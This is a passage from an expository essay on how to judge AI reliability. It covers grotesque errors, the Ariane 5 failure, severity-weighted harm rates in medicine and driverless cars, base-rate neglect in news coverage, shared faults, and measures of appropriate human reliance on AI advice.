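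- **Missing indicators** are checks that nobody thought to make. The software NarxCare wrongly flagged a woman called Kathryn as misusing drugs because her pets' prescriptions were under her name. Technical tests can't easily reveal such gaps, so Durán relies on debate among scientists, users and the public, which can sometimes override the other indicators. Doctors should also check the patient's history when the software produces such a serious result, though not after every output.

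The condition for missing indicators gives a lot of power to whoever takes part in the debate. Doctors who find NarxCare useful might confirm its reliability without asking many pet owners.

### When nobody can rerun the rocket

In June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up less than a minute after lift-off. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to guidance software taken from Ariane 4. During a calculation that served no purpose after lift-off, the software tried to convert a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed into a format that can't hold anything above 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed faster than Ariane 4, so the number was too large and the guidance computers shut down.

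A reviewer raised the Ariane 5 failure as an objection to Durán, since nobody could fly the rocket again to see whether the error would repeat. Durán replied that the fault lay in an incorrect indicator, so people should replace the indicator rather than dismiss the failure as bad luck. The case fits his account of inadequate indicators at least as well, because the software's record was good evidence of how it would perform on Ariane 4's flight path but poor evidence of how it would perform on Ariane 5's.

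The rocket's two guidance units also served, in effect, as a rerun test. They had identical hardware and software, and the backup failed 72 milliseconds before the active unit, for the same reason. Two random hardware faults were very unlikely to occur so close together, so the matching failures correctly pointed to the software, but too late to save the rocket. Investigators later reproduced the failure in simulations.

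The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board criticised the programme for concentrating on random failures. Its engineers had designed each guidance unit to shut down after any error, which makes sense if a working backup can take over. But both units ran the same software, so the same error shut down both, even though their hardware was working. A ground test with simulated Ariane 5 flight data would have exposed the fault.

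The engineers did not abandon the system after its grotesque error. ESA's *Ariane 501* (1996) announced that the programme would correct the guidance software, re-examine the other onboard software and make its tests more like real flights. Durán similarly recommends that when conditions change, reliance be suspended until someone has fixed the problem.

### When a chatbot repeats itself

Suppose a chatbot tells the patient with the irregular heartbeat that her blood thinner works only if she takes it in the dark. She asks again in four new conversations and gets the same answer each time. Durán's test correctly classifies this as a systematic fault, but the test is useful only to someone who already knows that the answer is wrong.

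The test also doesn't show how far the fault extends. The chatbot might be wrong about this one drug or about how to take any medicine. She could find out by asking about other drugs whose instructions she can check. Trained image classifiers usually give the same picture the same label every time, so the one that labelled the panda a gibbon would probably do so again. Durán's appeal to bad luck therefore covers few of the errors that worried Humphreys. As with the chatbot, though, a repeated error may affect only that one picture.

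A systematic fault can also produce a different error each time. Suppose the patient asks the chatbot for evidence, and in every conversation it cites a different clinical trial that doesn't exist. No two outputs are identical, so the test misses what is clearly a fault. Durán could count all the invented trials as the same error, but then someone has to decide which errors are alike.

One correct answer on a second attempt does not prove that the first error was bad luck. If a fault appears in 20% of runs, a single rerun has an 80% chance of not showing it. It takes 14 reruns to have a 95% chance of seeing the error again.

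### Putting a price on severity

A simpler reply to Humphreys is that people can use "reliable" to describe how often a system is right, and account for severity when they work out the expected harm of relying on it. Suppose each of the oncologist's 50 mistakes does one unit of harm, as do nine of the AI's ten. If the AI's remaining mistake is grotesque and does 30 units, the AI does 39 units of harm and is still the better choice. If the grotesque mistake does 60 units, the AI does 69 and the oncologist is better. The AI is right 99% of the time in both cases, so nobody has to revoke the judgment that it is reliable.

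This approach also lets the answer vary between people. Durán describes how the AI system BenevolentAI identified baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a treatment for COVID-19. The drug helped many patients, but it makes some other infections more likely, which is especially dangerous for people with weak immune systems. Durán concludes that the system remains reliable for everyone else. One could equally say that its recommendation was sound on average, but that following it would put some patients at much greater risk than others.

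Humphreys suggested a stricter rule, under which a system counts as reliable only if all its possible outputs fall within a fixed distance of the truth. Scientists would set the limit using people's judgments of how similar things are. But no finite test could show that a system meets this standard. Even after 3,000 outputs without a strange error, the 95% upper bound on the rate of such errors would still be 0.1%. The rule could also favour an oncologist who makes 50 familiar mistakes over an AI that makes nine familiar ones and one strange one. If all the mistakes are equally harmful, choosing the oncologist would harm 40 more patients.

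Weighing errors by the harm they do explains why a false match matters more in a murder case than in a photo album. It doesn't explain what is troubling about Roger, because calling a cube a hippopotamus may do no more harm than calling it a box.

### What a strange error reveals

Roger's mistake is troubling because it suggests that he wasn't recognising cubes the way everyone assumed. In a well-known example that Durán also mentions, a program for telling huskies from wolves relied on whether there was snow in the picture. It could do well as long as the wolves were in snow and the huskies weren't. A husky in snow would reveal the problem, because the program would label it a wolf.

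A single error can be strong evidence of this. Suppose people are 99% sure that Roger goes by shape and think there is a 1% chance that he goes by something else that usually accompanies cubes, such as a plain background. If he goes by shape, he would call a cube a hippopotamus once in a million pictures. If he goes by something else, he would do so once in 10,000. After one hippopotamus, the chance that he goes by something else rises from 1% to about 50%. If he had instead called the cube a box, a mistake equally likely either way, the chance would have stayed at 1%.

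One mistake doesn't mean that Roger will now do worse on the same kinds of pictures. His record on them is otherwise as good as before, so someone who needs more of them labelled has little reason to replace him. Someone who wants him to label cubes on a riverbank should test him first. Duede (2022) similarly argues in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence* that neural networks that do equally well in tests can behave very differently in use. Tests also often miss rare events, so he says test results alone can't justify believing that a model is reliable. A strange error may be the first sign of how a particular model behaves in use.

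How much people should learn from a grotesque error depends on what they assumed about the system. Someone who thought that a classifier recognised animals by their shape should change her mind after seeing the panda labelled a gibbon, while an engineer who never thought so has less to learn. The error also matters more for a security camera that criminals might try to fool than for a survey of wild pandas, where nobody is altering the photographs.

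Reliabilists can accept that a strange error sometimes removes justification. Beddor describes a museum visitor, Dina, who sees a sculpture that looks red. An employee tells her that it is white but lit by red lights. Even if the employee is mistaken and Dina's eyesight is excellent, she is no longer justified in believing that the sculpture is red. If the curator then explains that the employee was thinking of a different exhibit, she regains some of her justification. A strange error can similarly remove the justification for relying on a system, and finding its cause can restore some of it. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) allows for this by saying that a system's reliability gives people "defeasible reasons" to act on its outputs, meaning reasons that further evidence can overturn. Beddor warns, though, that reliabilists have had trouble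 explaining in their own terms how evidence removes justification.

The heart patient can treat a strange error the same way. Suppose she hears that her clinic's system once recommended a blood thinner for a broken tooth. She should think a hidden fault more likely and raise her estimate of the error rate, which may be reason enough to phone her pharmacist. If the clinic then finds that the system had misread a dental form, and her records contain no such form, she can return to roughly her earlier estimate.

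## The base rate of harm

The heart patient mainly wants to avoid being hurt, and an error rate doesn't measure how likely that is. Many errors do little damage, and somebody may catch a dangerous one before she swallows a tablet. The *base rate of harm* is how often use of a system leads to harm, per use, including the uses in which nothing went wrong. For severe harm, it is the product of three numbers:

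harm per use = e × s × a

Here e is the error rate, s is the share of errors that are severe, and a is the share of severe errors that nobody catches and somebody acts on. Suppose an AI errs in 2% of its recommendations, a tenth of those errors are severe, and patients act on half of the severe ones. The AI then seriously harms 0.02 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.001 of its patients, or one in 1,000. (This assumes that a severe error does serious harm every time someone acts on it. If some people are lucky, the true figure is lower.)

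### When severity outweighs frequency

Suppose a human expert errs in 50 out of 1,000 cases, and 2% of those errors are severe. The expert makes one severe error per 1,000 cases. Suppose an AI errs in only 10 out of 1,000 cases, but a third of its errors are severe, as they would be if mild, moderate and severe errors were equally common. The AI makes about 3.3 severe errors per 1,000 cases. If nobody catches any of these errors, a patient who cares only about severe harm should prefer the human, even though the human makes five times as many errors overall.

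If the AI erred in 2 cases out of 1,000, it would make 0.67 severe errors, and the same patient should prefer the AI. The break-even point is 3 errors in 1,000, because a third of them would be severe, so the AI would match the human's 1 severe error per 1,000 cases. The table shows how many severe errors the AI would make per 1,000 cases if a different share of its errors were severe.

| AI errors per 1,000 cases | If 2% are severe | If 10% are severe | If a third are severe |
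|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.2 | 0.67 |

Many people seem to believe that AI errs less often than humans but more severely. Even if they are right, this justifies distrusting an AI that errs 10 times in 1,000 but not one that errs twice in 1,000. Even at 10 errors in 1,000, the AI makes severe errors more often than the human only if more than a tenth of its errors are severe.

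The less severe errors also cause some harm. If the AI makes 10 errors in 1,000, about 7 are less severe, compared with 49 for the human. If a severe error is w times as bad as a less severe one, the human causes 49 + w units of harm and the AI causes 6.7 + 3.3w, so the AI is worse only if w is above about 18. For a patient comparing a fatal bleed with a day of nausea, w is easily above 18, but for someone choosing between two tax advisers it might not be.

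Checking can change the comparison again. If a pharmacist catches 70% of the AI's severe errors and nobody checks the human's, an AI that errs 10 times in 1,000 is back at the break-even point. If the pharmacist also catches half of the human's severe errors, she has to catch 85% of the AI's for the two to stay even. That may not be hard when the AI's worst errors are absurd, since few pharmacists would dispense a blood thinner for a broken tooth. If only 5% of the AI's severe errors got past her, the AI would seriously harm 0.17 patients in 1,000. An AI whose worst errors look like ordinary prescriptions would be much more dangerous at the same error rate.

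### Errors that change nothing

Published error rates often count every kind of mistake equally. Allaf and Ozcan (2026), in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, put 100 questions about orthodontics to five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.5, in May and June 2026. They found at least one hallucination, meaning a claim or reference that no source supports, in 449 of the 500 answers (90%). But only 65 answers (13%) contained something that could change a patient's treatment, such as a detailed description of a treatment protocol that doesn't exist. The most common problem was a reference that the researchers couldn't verify, which wastes a dentist's time but doesn't affect the patient's treatment.

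The two measures also rank models differently. The share of answers with any hallucination ranged from 73% to 100% across models. The share with a clinically important one ranged only from 10% to 16%, with no reliable difference between any two models. A dentist who chose the model with the fewest hallucinations would therefore mostly be choosing the one with the most accurate references.

Neither figure is a rate for ordinary use. Allaf and Ozcan put an invented detail, such as a nonexistent brand of bracket, in 45 of the questions to test whether the models would accept it. They also judged for themselves which errors were clinically important, and no human orthodontists answered the same questions.

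Researchers who study AI summaries of medical records have paid even less attention to severity. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* describes a review by Bednarczyk and colleagues of 30 such studies, only one of which analysed the risk to patients. Hallucination rates in the literature ranged from 1.47% to 61.6%. To choose a product from these figures, a hospital would need to know what each study counted as a hallucination and what a doctor would have done with the false details.

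### Severe errors in medical advice

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, measured frequency and severity together. They took 100 cases in which primary care doctors had asked specialists at Stanford for advice, and altered details to protect the patients. For each case, three physicians rated possible actions (4,249 across all cases), such as ordering a scan or starting a drug, by how much harm would follow from taking or omitting them. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians considered it severe.

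The latest version covers systems that the researchers tested between April and June 2026. Depending on the system, the advice could have led to severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, compared with 37% for doing nothing. So even the worst system was safer than doing nothing for these patients. But their doctors had already thought they needed a specialist, and doing nothing is much safer for someone with a cold.

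In the first version, 31 models each made between 12 and 40 severe errors over the 100 cases, along with 57 to 181 moderate ones and 104 to 254 mild ones. If one model had the lowest count in all three categories and another had the highest, then about 7% of the first model's errors and 8% of the second's were severe, far less than a third. But even the best models averaged more than one error per case, so a small share of severe errors still put many patients at risk.

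About three quarters of the severe errors in that version were omissions, such as failing to recommend a critical test. An omission harms the patient only if the reader treats the advice as complete. A cardiologist who reads a plan without a kidney test will probably order the test anyway, while a patient reading it alone has no reason to think anything is missing. The value of a for the same answer can therefore be low for one reader and high for another. Wu and colleagues accordingly describe their figures as indicators for a chosen set of cases, not as rates of harm in real clinics. Their automatic grader also often counted an action as missing when the AI had implied it without stating it.

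The comparison with doctors is less complete. In the first version, ten internists worked through 30 of the cases without AI. On a safety score that weighted errors by severity, the best model beat the internists by 9.7 percentage points, and the internists beat the weakest models by 19.2. For the newer version, 101 physicians wrote plans with and without help from GPT-5.4, and those with help scored significantly higher. Wu and colleagues graded these plans on a combined measure of how many appropriate actions they included and how few inappropriate ones. They don't give the share of cases in which an unaided physician's plan could have led to severe harm, which the heart patient would need to compare an AI with her doctor.

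The physicians often left out good suggestions from the AI. If they had added all of its recommendations to their own plans, they would have scored higher than they did, and higher than the AI. In this setting, ignoring the AI probably caused more potential harm than following it.

### From bad advice to sick patients

Researchers can measure *a* only by seeing what people do with an AI's advice. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, observed this at 16 clinics in Kenya run by the company Penda Health. Most of the staff are clinical officers, who diagnose and prescribe without being physicians. Between July and September 2024, staff could click a button in a patient's record to get advice from GPT-4o. A panel of Kenyan doctors later reviewed 1,469 of these consultations.

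The panel judged the AI's advice potentially harmful in 115 consultations (7.8%). It considered the safety concern major in 37 of these, or 32%. The clinicians fully or partly adopted the harmful advice in 67, or 58%. Multiplying the three shares gives

0.078 × 0.32 × 0.58 ≈ 0.015,

or about 15 seriously risky decisions per 1,000 consultations, if clinicians adopted the worst advice as often as the rest.

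This probably overestimates harm. When the researchers followed up the cases, they found no patient whose health had suffered as a result. They also reviewed the 37 major concerns again and concluded that many were matters of judgment. In most of them, the AI had gone along with a mistake already in the clinician's notes. One reviewer had raised 10 of the 37.

The notes clinicians wrote before asking the AI carried a severe or life-threatening risk in 137 consultations, or about 93 per 1,000. The panel used different scales for the notes and the advice, so this rate isn't strictly comparable with the rate for the advice, but there was clearly already serious risk before the AI was involved. The AI's advice led clinicians to remove or reduce a risk in 118 consultations, and they took up harmful advice in 67. They were worse at recognising good advice than bad. By the researchers' count, they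 acted on 58% of the harmful advice and 22% of the beneficial advice.

Without a control group, Agweyu and colleagues couldn't say whether patients did better or worse overall. Penda then built a version called AI Consult that reviewed each visit automatically and interrupted the clinician only for serious problems. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned clinicians to work with or without AI Consult and compared 39,849 visits from early 2025. Physicians who didn't know which group a visit came from rated a sample of 5,666. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. OpenAI, whose GPT-4o model the system used, paid for the study and helped write it.

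The study also shows that errors can be much more common than harm. Korom and colleagues calculate that AI Consult prevented a treatment error in one in every 13.9 visits. Together with the 13% reduction, this implies that clinicians made treatment errors in about 55% of visits without the AI and about 48% with it. Yet when Penda phoned patients eight days later, only 4.3% of those treated without the AI and 3.8% of those treated with it said they weren't feeling better, and chance could explain that difference. Most people who visit a clinic with a cough recover even if the clinician records the wrong treatment.

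A randomised trial in the same clinics measured patient outcomes directly. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) followed 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the AI and 2.0% of the others. The groups came from different mixes of clinics, and after adjustment for clinic and clinician, the estimate slightly favoured the AI. The result was compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients with the AI to one more.

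Fourteen patients in the AI group and 17 in the other died or went into hospital. Independent reviewers attributed none of these cases to the AI. This makes a large increase in serious harm unlikely, but the researchers' simulations suggested that detecting a modest change in events this rare would take more than 100,000 patients. Experts also reviewed 1,000 of the AI's most urgent warnings from the trial and considered 4.2% of them at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate, though this bad advice had no detectable effect on how patients fared.

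Trials of this kind measure harm without anyone having to estimate e, s or a, because a patient who dies after bad advice counts against the AI whether or not anyone recognises the advice as bad. They can also reveal what people lose by refusing an AI. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* reports a trial with 15,965 hospital patients, in which an AI read heart traces and warned doctors about patients at high risk of dying. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients died in the group with warnings and 4.3% in the group without. That is about seven fewer deaths per 1,000 patients, including any deaths that false alarms might have caused. A doctor who ignored such warnings because AI sometimes errs would be giving up this benefit. (The result can't be transferred to chatbots, since reading heart traces is a narrow task and the system was not a language model.)

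### Driving

Data on harm are better for driverless cars than for most AI systems, because a crash is easier to identify than bad advice. Waymo publishes crash rates per million miles for its cars and for human drivers in the same areas. These figures cover surface streets up to June 2026.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 |
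| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 |

Over its 271 million miles, Waymo had about 180 crashes with injuries, three of them serious. Human drivers would have had about 1,020 over the same distance, 58 of them serious. The cars therefore have a lower e in the formula. They also have a lower s, because under 2% of their injury crashes were serious, compared with almost 6% for humans. There is no separate a, because nobody can intercept a crash after it has happened.

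US regulators estimate that drivers don't report 32% of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo adjusts its estimate of the human injury crash rate upward. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't correct the human rate for serious crashes, which if anything makes human drivers look safer than they are.

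A careful driver could object that the human average includes drunk drivers and old cars. Waymo has no figures for sober and attentive drivers, because nobody records how many miles they drive. But if such a driver had injury crashes at half the average rate, that would be about 1.9 per million miles, still nearly three times Waymo's rate. As for old cars, Waymo describes a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, in which its cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars in general and 90% fewer than those from recent model years.

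Waymo doesn't publish a comparison for deaths because its cars haven't driven far enough to make one reliable. People who mainly fear a fatal crash have to infer that risk from the data on serious injuries. This is reasonable but uncertain, because a car could avoid most serious injuries and still have a rare fault that kills.

### News and law

The figures for news measure how often chatbots make errors, not how much harm the errors cause. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *7 ways we're trusting AI too much*, cites a 2025 BBC study in which more than half of leading chatbots' answers about the news contained significant errors. About a fifth introduced factual mistakes, such as wrong dates or names, and the chatbots had altered or invented about one in eight of the quotations they attributed to BBC articles. A reader who learns the wrong date for a minister's speech usually does nothing with it,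 but the wrong date for an election may cause them to miss the vote. To estimate harm, researchers would have to separate these cases and count how many people acted on the answers. They would also need to give the same test to human journalists, whose articles contain mistakes too.

Legal errors also vary in how much harm they do. On the test of Colombian law described earlier, even the best model got 9.5% of the questions wrong, but those errors didn't affect anyone's case. An invented reference wastes a little of a dentist's time, but it can do severe harm in a lawyer's court filing because the client's argument may depend on it. A lawyer who looks up every case is certain to catch the invented ones, so the harm from them is close to zero however often the AI produces them. But the AI's error rate matters a great deal for someone who represents herself in court and doesn't know where to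 look cases up.

### Failures without a denominator

Most people learn about AI's mistakes from the news, not from evaluations. Stokel-Walker's article, for example, collects cases in which trusting AI went badly, from a therapy chatbot that missed signs of suicidal intent to people who felt bereft when an update changed their AI companion. Its readers learn several ways AI can fail but not how often it does, because uses that go well rarely make the news. Psychologists call the resulting mistake *base-rate neglect*, which means judging how likely something is from striking examples and ignoring how common it is overall.

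Even a system that is much safer than people can produce a steady supply of bad news. Waymo says its cars drive more than 4 million miles a week. At its published crash rate, they would have between two and three injury crashes a week, enough for a new story every few days. Human drivers would have about 15 over the same distance, but local papers wouldn't treat most of them as evidence that people drive badly. If Waymo doubled its mileage and lowered its crash rate by a quarter, it would have about four injury crashes a week, and people who counted headlines would think the cars were getting worse.

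The numerators can also differ in what they include. Companies that run driverless cars must report any contact that causes or allegedly causes damage, and in 41% of Waymo's reported collisions the impact changed a vehicle's speed by less than one mile per hour. Human drivers don't report about 60% of crashes that damage only property. Nationally, human drivers have 1.9 crashes per million miles, but 3.3 vehicles crash per million miles because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. An analyst who compares Waymo's rate of crashed vehicles with 1.9 instead of 3.3 will make the cars look 70% worse than they should.

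According to Stokel-Walker, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has acknowledged that about 500,000 people a week show signs of psychosis or suicidal thoughts in their conversations with ChatGPT. If 500 million people used it in a week, that would be one in a thousand. Calculating a rate of harm would also require knowing how many of the 500,000 were already in that state when they opened the app, and whether the conversation made them better or worse. Without that information, the figure is compatible with either a large benefit or a disaster.

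The examples so far suggest that incident reports make AI look more dangerous than it is, but unnoticed harm makes it look safer. If a chatbot fails to mention that a symptom needs urgent attention, the user may never connect her later illness with the conversation. This matters a lot if omissions are as common among severe errors as Wu and colleagues found. Harm from a loan refusal or a bad investment tip is also hard to trace, and people who feel foolish for believing a chatbot may not tell anyone.

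The results from Kenya show how much the measured rate of harm can depend on who reviews the cases. Korom and colleagues report that Penda's own quality team reviewed 100 random cases from the first version of the AI. One had too few notes to assess, and the team found nothing unsafe in the other 99. The independent panel later judged 7.8% of that version's advice potentially harmful. If both groups had used the same standard and the true rate was 7.8%, the chance of 99 clean cases would have been about 1 in 3,000, so they almost certainly used different standards. Counting only the panel's major concerns raises the chance to 8%, in which case the two results may not conflict. During the rollout in 2025, Penda's safety reports contained no case in which the AI's advice had directly caused harm, but such reports depend on someone noticing an injury and suspecting the AI.

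A single incident can still be important if it reveals a cause. Stokel-Walker's article includes the case of Adam Raine, who took his own life at 16 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, and whose parents are suing OpenAI. His father testified to the US Senate that the company's systems had flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, and the article adds that nobody at the company contacted his parents or the authorities. If this is right, the software detected the danger, but the company either had no procedure for acting on it or had one that failed. Other teenagers would have faced the same gap. A parent can reasonably respond to that without knowing how many conversations end badly, but would be wrong to conclude that most of them do.

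### Conditions that the record leaves out

A low rate of harm applies only to the conditions in which it was measured. Waymo's figures come from five metropolitan areas without much snow, and exclude freeways, where the company has so far driven relatively little. Its 271 million miles are therefore almost no evidence of how safely its cars would drive on a freeway in a blizzard. More miles in Phoenix would reduce the margin of error, but wouldn't add evidence about those conditions.

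When conditions change, the rate of harm has to be measured again, and the rarest harms take the longest to measure. Waymo reports that after it moved into Atlanta, its cars covered 5.4 million miles there without a crash that caused serious injury or death. An average human driver would have had about 1.2 such crashes over that distance, but would have had none about 30% of the time, so the absence of severe crashes is only weak evidence that the cars are safer. More common crashes provide better evidence. The cars had 86% fewer crashes with injuries and 94% fewer with airbag deployments than human drivers, and chance is a very unlikely explanation for either difference. Frequent, less serious errors can therefore give an early indication of whether a system still works in a new place, but only if they have the same causes as the severe ones.

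### One fault and many users

Doctors make different mistakes on different days, but if a thousand clinics use the same AI, a single fault can harm patients in all of them at once. A low rate of harm in the past is a poor guide to how likely this is.

Suppose a million patients a year need a certain medical decision, and doctors seriously harm one in 1,000 of them, or 1,000 a year. An AI would seriously harm only 200 in an ordinary year, but each year there is also a 1% chance that an update introduces a fault that harms 5% of patients, or 50,000 people, before anyone notices. Averaged over many years, the fault adds 500 victims a year, so the AI harms 700 and is still safer than the doctors. But there is a 90% chance that the fault won't appear in the first ten years, in which case everyone will think that the AI harms only 200 patients a year.

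The AI is safer than the doctors only if the yearly chance of such a fault is below 1.6%, and no record of ordinary length could establish that. For faults that affect everyone at once, the strength of the evidence depends on the number of updates and hardly at all on the number of patients. Ten years without a fault include ten million decisions but only ten yearly updates. Under the upper-bound method for error-free records, those ten years rule out only a yearly chance above 26%.

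AI systems often share weaknesses, which limits how much using several of them reduces this danger. Allaf and Ozcan found that clinically important errors were heavily concentrated on the same questions, so when one model went wrong, the others tended to as well. Their scoring explains part of this overlap, because nearly all such errors could occur only on questions with an invented detail. Still, a clinic that replaced one of these models with another would have gained little protection against errors on that kind of question.

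Human experts can also share a fault. If a medical guideline recommends the wrong dose, thousands of doctors may prescribe it for years. But an update can change an AI's advice everywhere overnight, whereas doctors read the guideline at different times, some of them disagree with it, and a few will notice their patients getting worse.

How quickly people discover a fault matters as much as how likely it is. If the country in the example noticed the fault after a week instead of a year, the fault would harm about 960 patients instead of 50,000, and would add about 10 a year to the long-run average instead of 500. The AI would then be much safer than the doctors even if the yearly chance of a fault were several times higher. A health service could get most of this benefit by giving each update to a few clinics first and comparing their patients with everyone else's.

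The possibility of a shared fault affects an individual patient less. It raises her average risk in this example from 0.2 to 0.7 in 1,000, which is still below the doctors' 1 in 1,000. A health minister could reasonably refuse to let one system make every decision in the country and still advise a relative to follow that system's decisions.

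## Calibrated trust and how it is measured

Measuring a system's errors and harms helps people only if their trust reflects the results. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes a cruise ship that drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground because its crew did not step in when the automatic navigation failed. It also describes paper mill workers who rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. *Calibrated trust*, or trust that matches how reliable a system is on the task at hand, would avoid both mistakes.

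Lee and See define trust as the attitude that something will help a person achieve her goals when she is uncertain and vulnerable. They call trust that exceeds a system's capabilities "overtrust" and trust that falls short of them "distrust". On that definition distrust is always a mistake, so asking when it is rational would make no sense. Calling the shortfall "under-trust" is clearer, and it leaves "distrust" to mean wariness, which may or may not fit the evidence.

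A person's trust in an AI can be right on average but wrong for every task. Suppose, as before, that a medical AI errs in 1% of its answers about what drugs do and 10% of its answers about who should take them. A patient who asks equally many questions of each kind, and always expects a 5.5% chance of error, trusts the AI too little about what drugs do and too much about who should take them. Lee and See would say that her trust lacks *functional specificity*, because it doesn't distinguish between the system's functions. Trust can also lack *temporal specificity*, if it doesn't change when the system's performance does.

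### Belief, reliance and discrimination

Calibrated trust is an attitude, while *appropriate reliance* is behaviour that researchers usually define as accepting an AI's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. A calibrated belief about a system's accuracy doesn't settle how much to rely on it. If a patient knows that a system's recommendations are right 90% of the time and can't check them, she should follow none of them if her reliance threshold is a 5% error rate and all of them if it is 20%.

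Nor does a calibrated belief mean relying on a system in proportion to its accuracy. Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time and its user 60% of the time, independently of each other, and mistakes all cost the same. It may seem fair to follow the AI in 80% of cases and her own judgment in the rest. If she picks those cases at random, her accuracy is

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 76%.

If she followed the AI every time, she would be right 80% of the time. To do better, she needs discrimination, the ability to tell which of the AI's answers are wrong. If she replaced the AI's answer with her own only when the AI was wrong, she would be right 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 92% of the time.

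Unless the user who is right 76% of the time learns to tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones, she can improve only by accepting its answers more often. A researcher using the usual definition of appropriate reliance would be misled into concluding that her main problem was over-reliance, because 16 of her 24 mistakes in every 100 cases come from accepting a wrong answer from the AI.

Perfect discrimination is an unrealistic standard. Peters, Biermeier and Scharlau (2026) point out in *Assessing healthy distrust in human-AI interaction* that someone who always knew whether the AI was right might not need it.

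### Two ways to lose

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proposes a fairer standard, which compares a person with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same information and uses it as well as possible. The person first answers alone, then sees the AI's answer and makes a final choice.

Suppose a trainee reads 1,000 heart traces and says whether each shows an irregular rhythm. The trainee is right 60% of the time and the AI 80%, as before. They disagree about 440 traces, of which the AI gets 320 right and the trainee 120. Of these 440 traces, 360 are clean and 80 are noisy, and anyone can see which are which. The AI is right about 300 of the clean traces but only 20 of the noisy ones.

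Guo and colleagues' method then has four steps:

1. **Find the rational baseline**, the better of always following the AI and always following one's own judgment. Here it is 80%.
2. **Find the rational benchmark**, the ideal decision-maker's score. She follows the AI on clean recordings and her own judgment on noisy ones, which gives 84%. The 4 points between the baseline and the benchmark are the most that combining the two can add.
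3. **Measure the person's reliance level**, the share of disagreements in which she chooses the AI's answer. The ideal level here is 360 out of 440, or 82%. Then work out the best score anyone could get at the person's actual level. The gap between this score and the benchmark is her *reliance loss*, the cost of relying on the AI too much or too little overall.
4. **Compare that score with her actual score.** The gap is her *discrimination loss*, the cost of following the AI in the wrong cases.

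Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the difference from the second step, so a loss of 1 equals everything a person could have gained by combining her judgment with the AI's. When the AI is so much better than people that this difference is close to zero, the divided losses become very large, and the undivided losses, in percentage points, are easier to interpret.

Two trainees can get the same score for different reasons. Mara follows the AI in 276 of the clean disagreements and none of the noisy ones, while Tom follows it in 312 and 48. If each picks these cases at random within each kind of recording, both get 78.4% of the traces right, 5.6 points below the benchmark. Mara overrules the AI on all the noisy recordings, where it is weakest, but follows it in only 63% of disagreements overall, so her loss is entirely a reliance loss. Tom relies on the AI exactly as often as he should,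 so his loss is entirely a discrimination loss.

This makes a charge of irrational distrust testable. The charge holds if someone follows the AI less often than the ideal decision-maker would, and if this makes their decisions worse by enough to matter. Both are true of Mara. The same charge against Tom would fail, even though his score is no better than hers. It would help to tell him that the AI struggles with noisy recordings, but not to tell him to trust it more.

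A reliance loss does not prove irrationality. The ideal decision-maker knows how often the AI is right on each kind of recording, and perhaps nobody has told Mara. Her caution may then fit her evidence, and the 5.6-point loss may come from not knowing the AI's accuracy. A researcher could find out by showing her the AI's record and testing her again. If she still overruled it just as often, the case that she is irrational would be much stronger.

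Guo and colleagues reanalysed three earlier experiments. In the first, people answered multiple-choice questions from a law school admission test with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. The original researchers suspected that explanations had made people rely on the AI too much. People did rely on it somewhat too much, but the resulting reliance loss was small. Most of their loss was discrimination loss, which came from accepting the AI's answers on the wrong questions. In the second experiment, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better at this that even an ideal decision-maker would barely have outperformed someone who always followed it, so the experiment could hardly have shown people improving on the AI. In the third, people predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. Those who made their own prediction first had a lower reliance loss but a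 slightly higher discrimination loss.

The benchmark is hard to estimate when every case is different. In their main analysis, Guo and colleagues treated the outcome of each case as something the ideal decision-maker could have known. In the heart-trace example, this would raise the benchmark from 84% to 92% and make both trainees look much worse at discrimination than they are. Guo and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with similar cases grouped together and reached the same conclusions. Their method also can't separate discrimination losses caused by misjudging the AI from those caused by misjudging oneself.

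### What common measures count

Most researchers use simpler measures. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found little agreement about what to count. Ten used what the paper calls the traditional view, which is based only on whether the AI was right and whether the person's final answer was right. If a trainee and the AI both misread a trace and she keeps her answer, this counts as over-reliance, even though the AI did not change her answer. That would happen on 80 of the 1,000 heart traces.

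Ten other experiments counted only cases in which the AI's advice could have made a difference. *Relative AI reliance* takes the cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right, and gives the share in which she switched to the AI's answer. *Relative self-reliance* takes the cases where she was right at first and the AI was wrong, and gives the share in which she kept her own. (The remaining two experiments asked whether the AI's influence on people was beneficial or harmful.) For the heart traces, the measures come out as follows:

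| | Ideal decision-maker | Mara | Tom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers that match the AI's | 92% | 84% | 92% |
| AI followed when the two disagree | 82% | 63% | 82% |
| Relative AI reliance | 94% | 72% | 85% |
| Relative self-reliance | 50% | 62% | 27% |
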